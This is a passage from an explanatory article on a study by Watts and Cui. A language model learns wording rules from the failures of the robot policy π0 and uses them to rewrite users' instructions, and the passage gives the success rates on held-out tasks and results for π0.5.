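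Watts and Cui use failures differently, to rewrite users' instructions without changing π0. They collected 5,453 scores showing how well π0 handled particular wordings of particular tasks, and had a language model turn them into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping the word "plate" and never using "dish" instead. When someone gives the robot an instruction, another model rewrites it once according to the rules.

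The paper tested the rules on 12 tasks that had contributed no scores. A control group used the same rewriting model with a single generic rule, to separate the effect of the learned rules from that of rephrasing alone. The last two columns are calculated from the relative gains the paper reports with Claude as the rewriter.

| Source of the instructions | Unchanged (%) | Rewritten without the learned rules (%) | Rewritten with them (%) |
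|---|---|---|---|
| Convoluted, by a VLM | 24.5 | 24.4 | 30.9 |
| Natural, by a VLM | 26.0 | 29.9 | 31.3 |
| Natural, by people | 23.0 | 25.2 | 28.0 |

For human instructions, a little under half of the five-point gain came from rewriting in general and the rest from the rules. Rules that a program learned from a model's failures on some tasks helped with what people said about other tasks, and using them worked better than ordinary rephrasing, which is the result a test by repair should look for. The gain is modest, and the robot still failed more than 70% of the time.

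When the team searched for the best wording for each task, the gap between tasks with familiar and unfamiliar objects shrank from 21 points to 3. To rule out luck, they chose the phrases on 18 layouts of the scene and confirmed the gain on six others.

Rules for π0.5 raised its success from 93.6% to 97.8% on tasks it had trained on and made no difference on the rest. Replacing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" with "stove" raised success by 45 points on phrases that used those words, but only about 9 of the 200 test phrases did, so the average gain was about two points. A VLM wrote the 200 phrases, and it is still unknown how often people would say "hot plate" to a robot.
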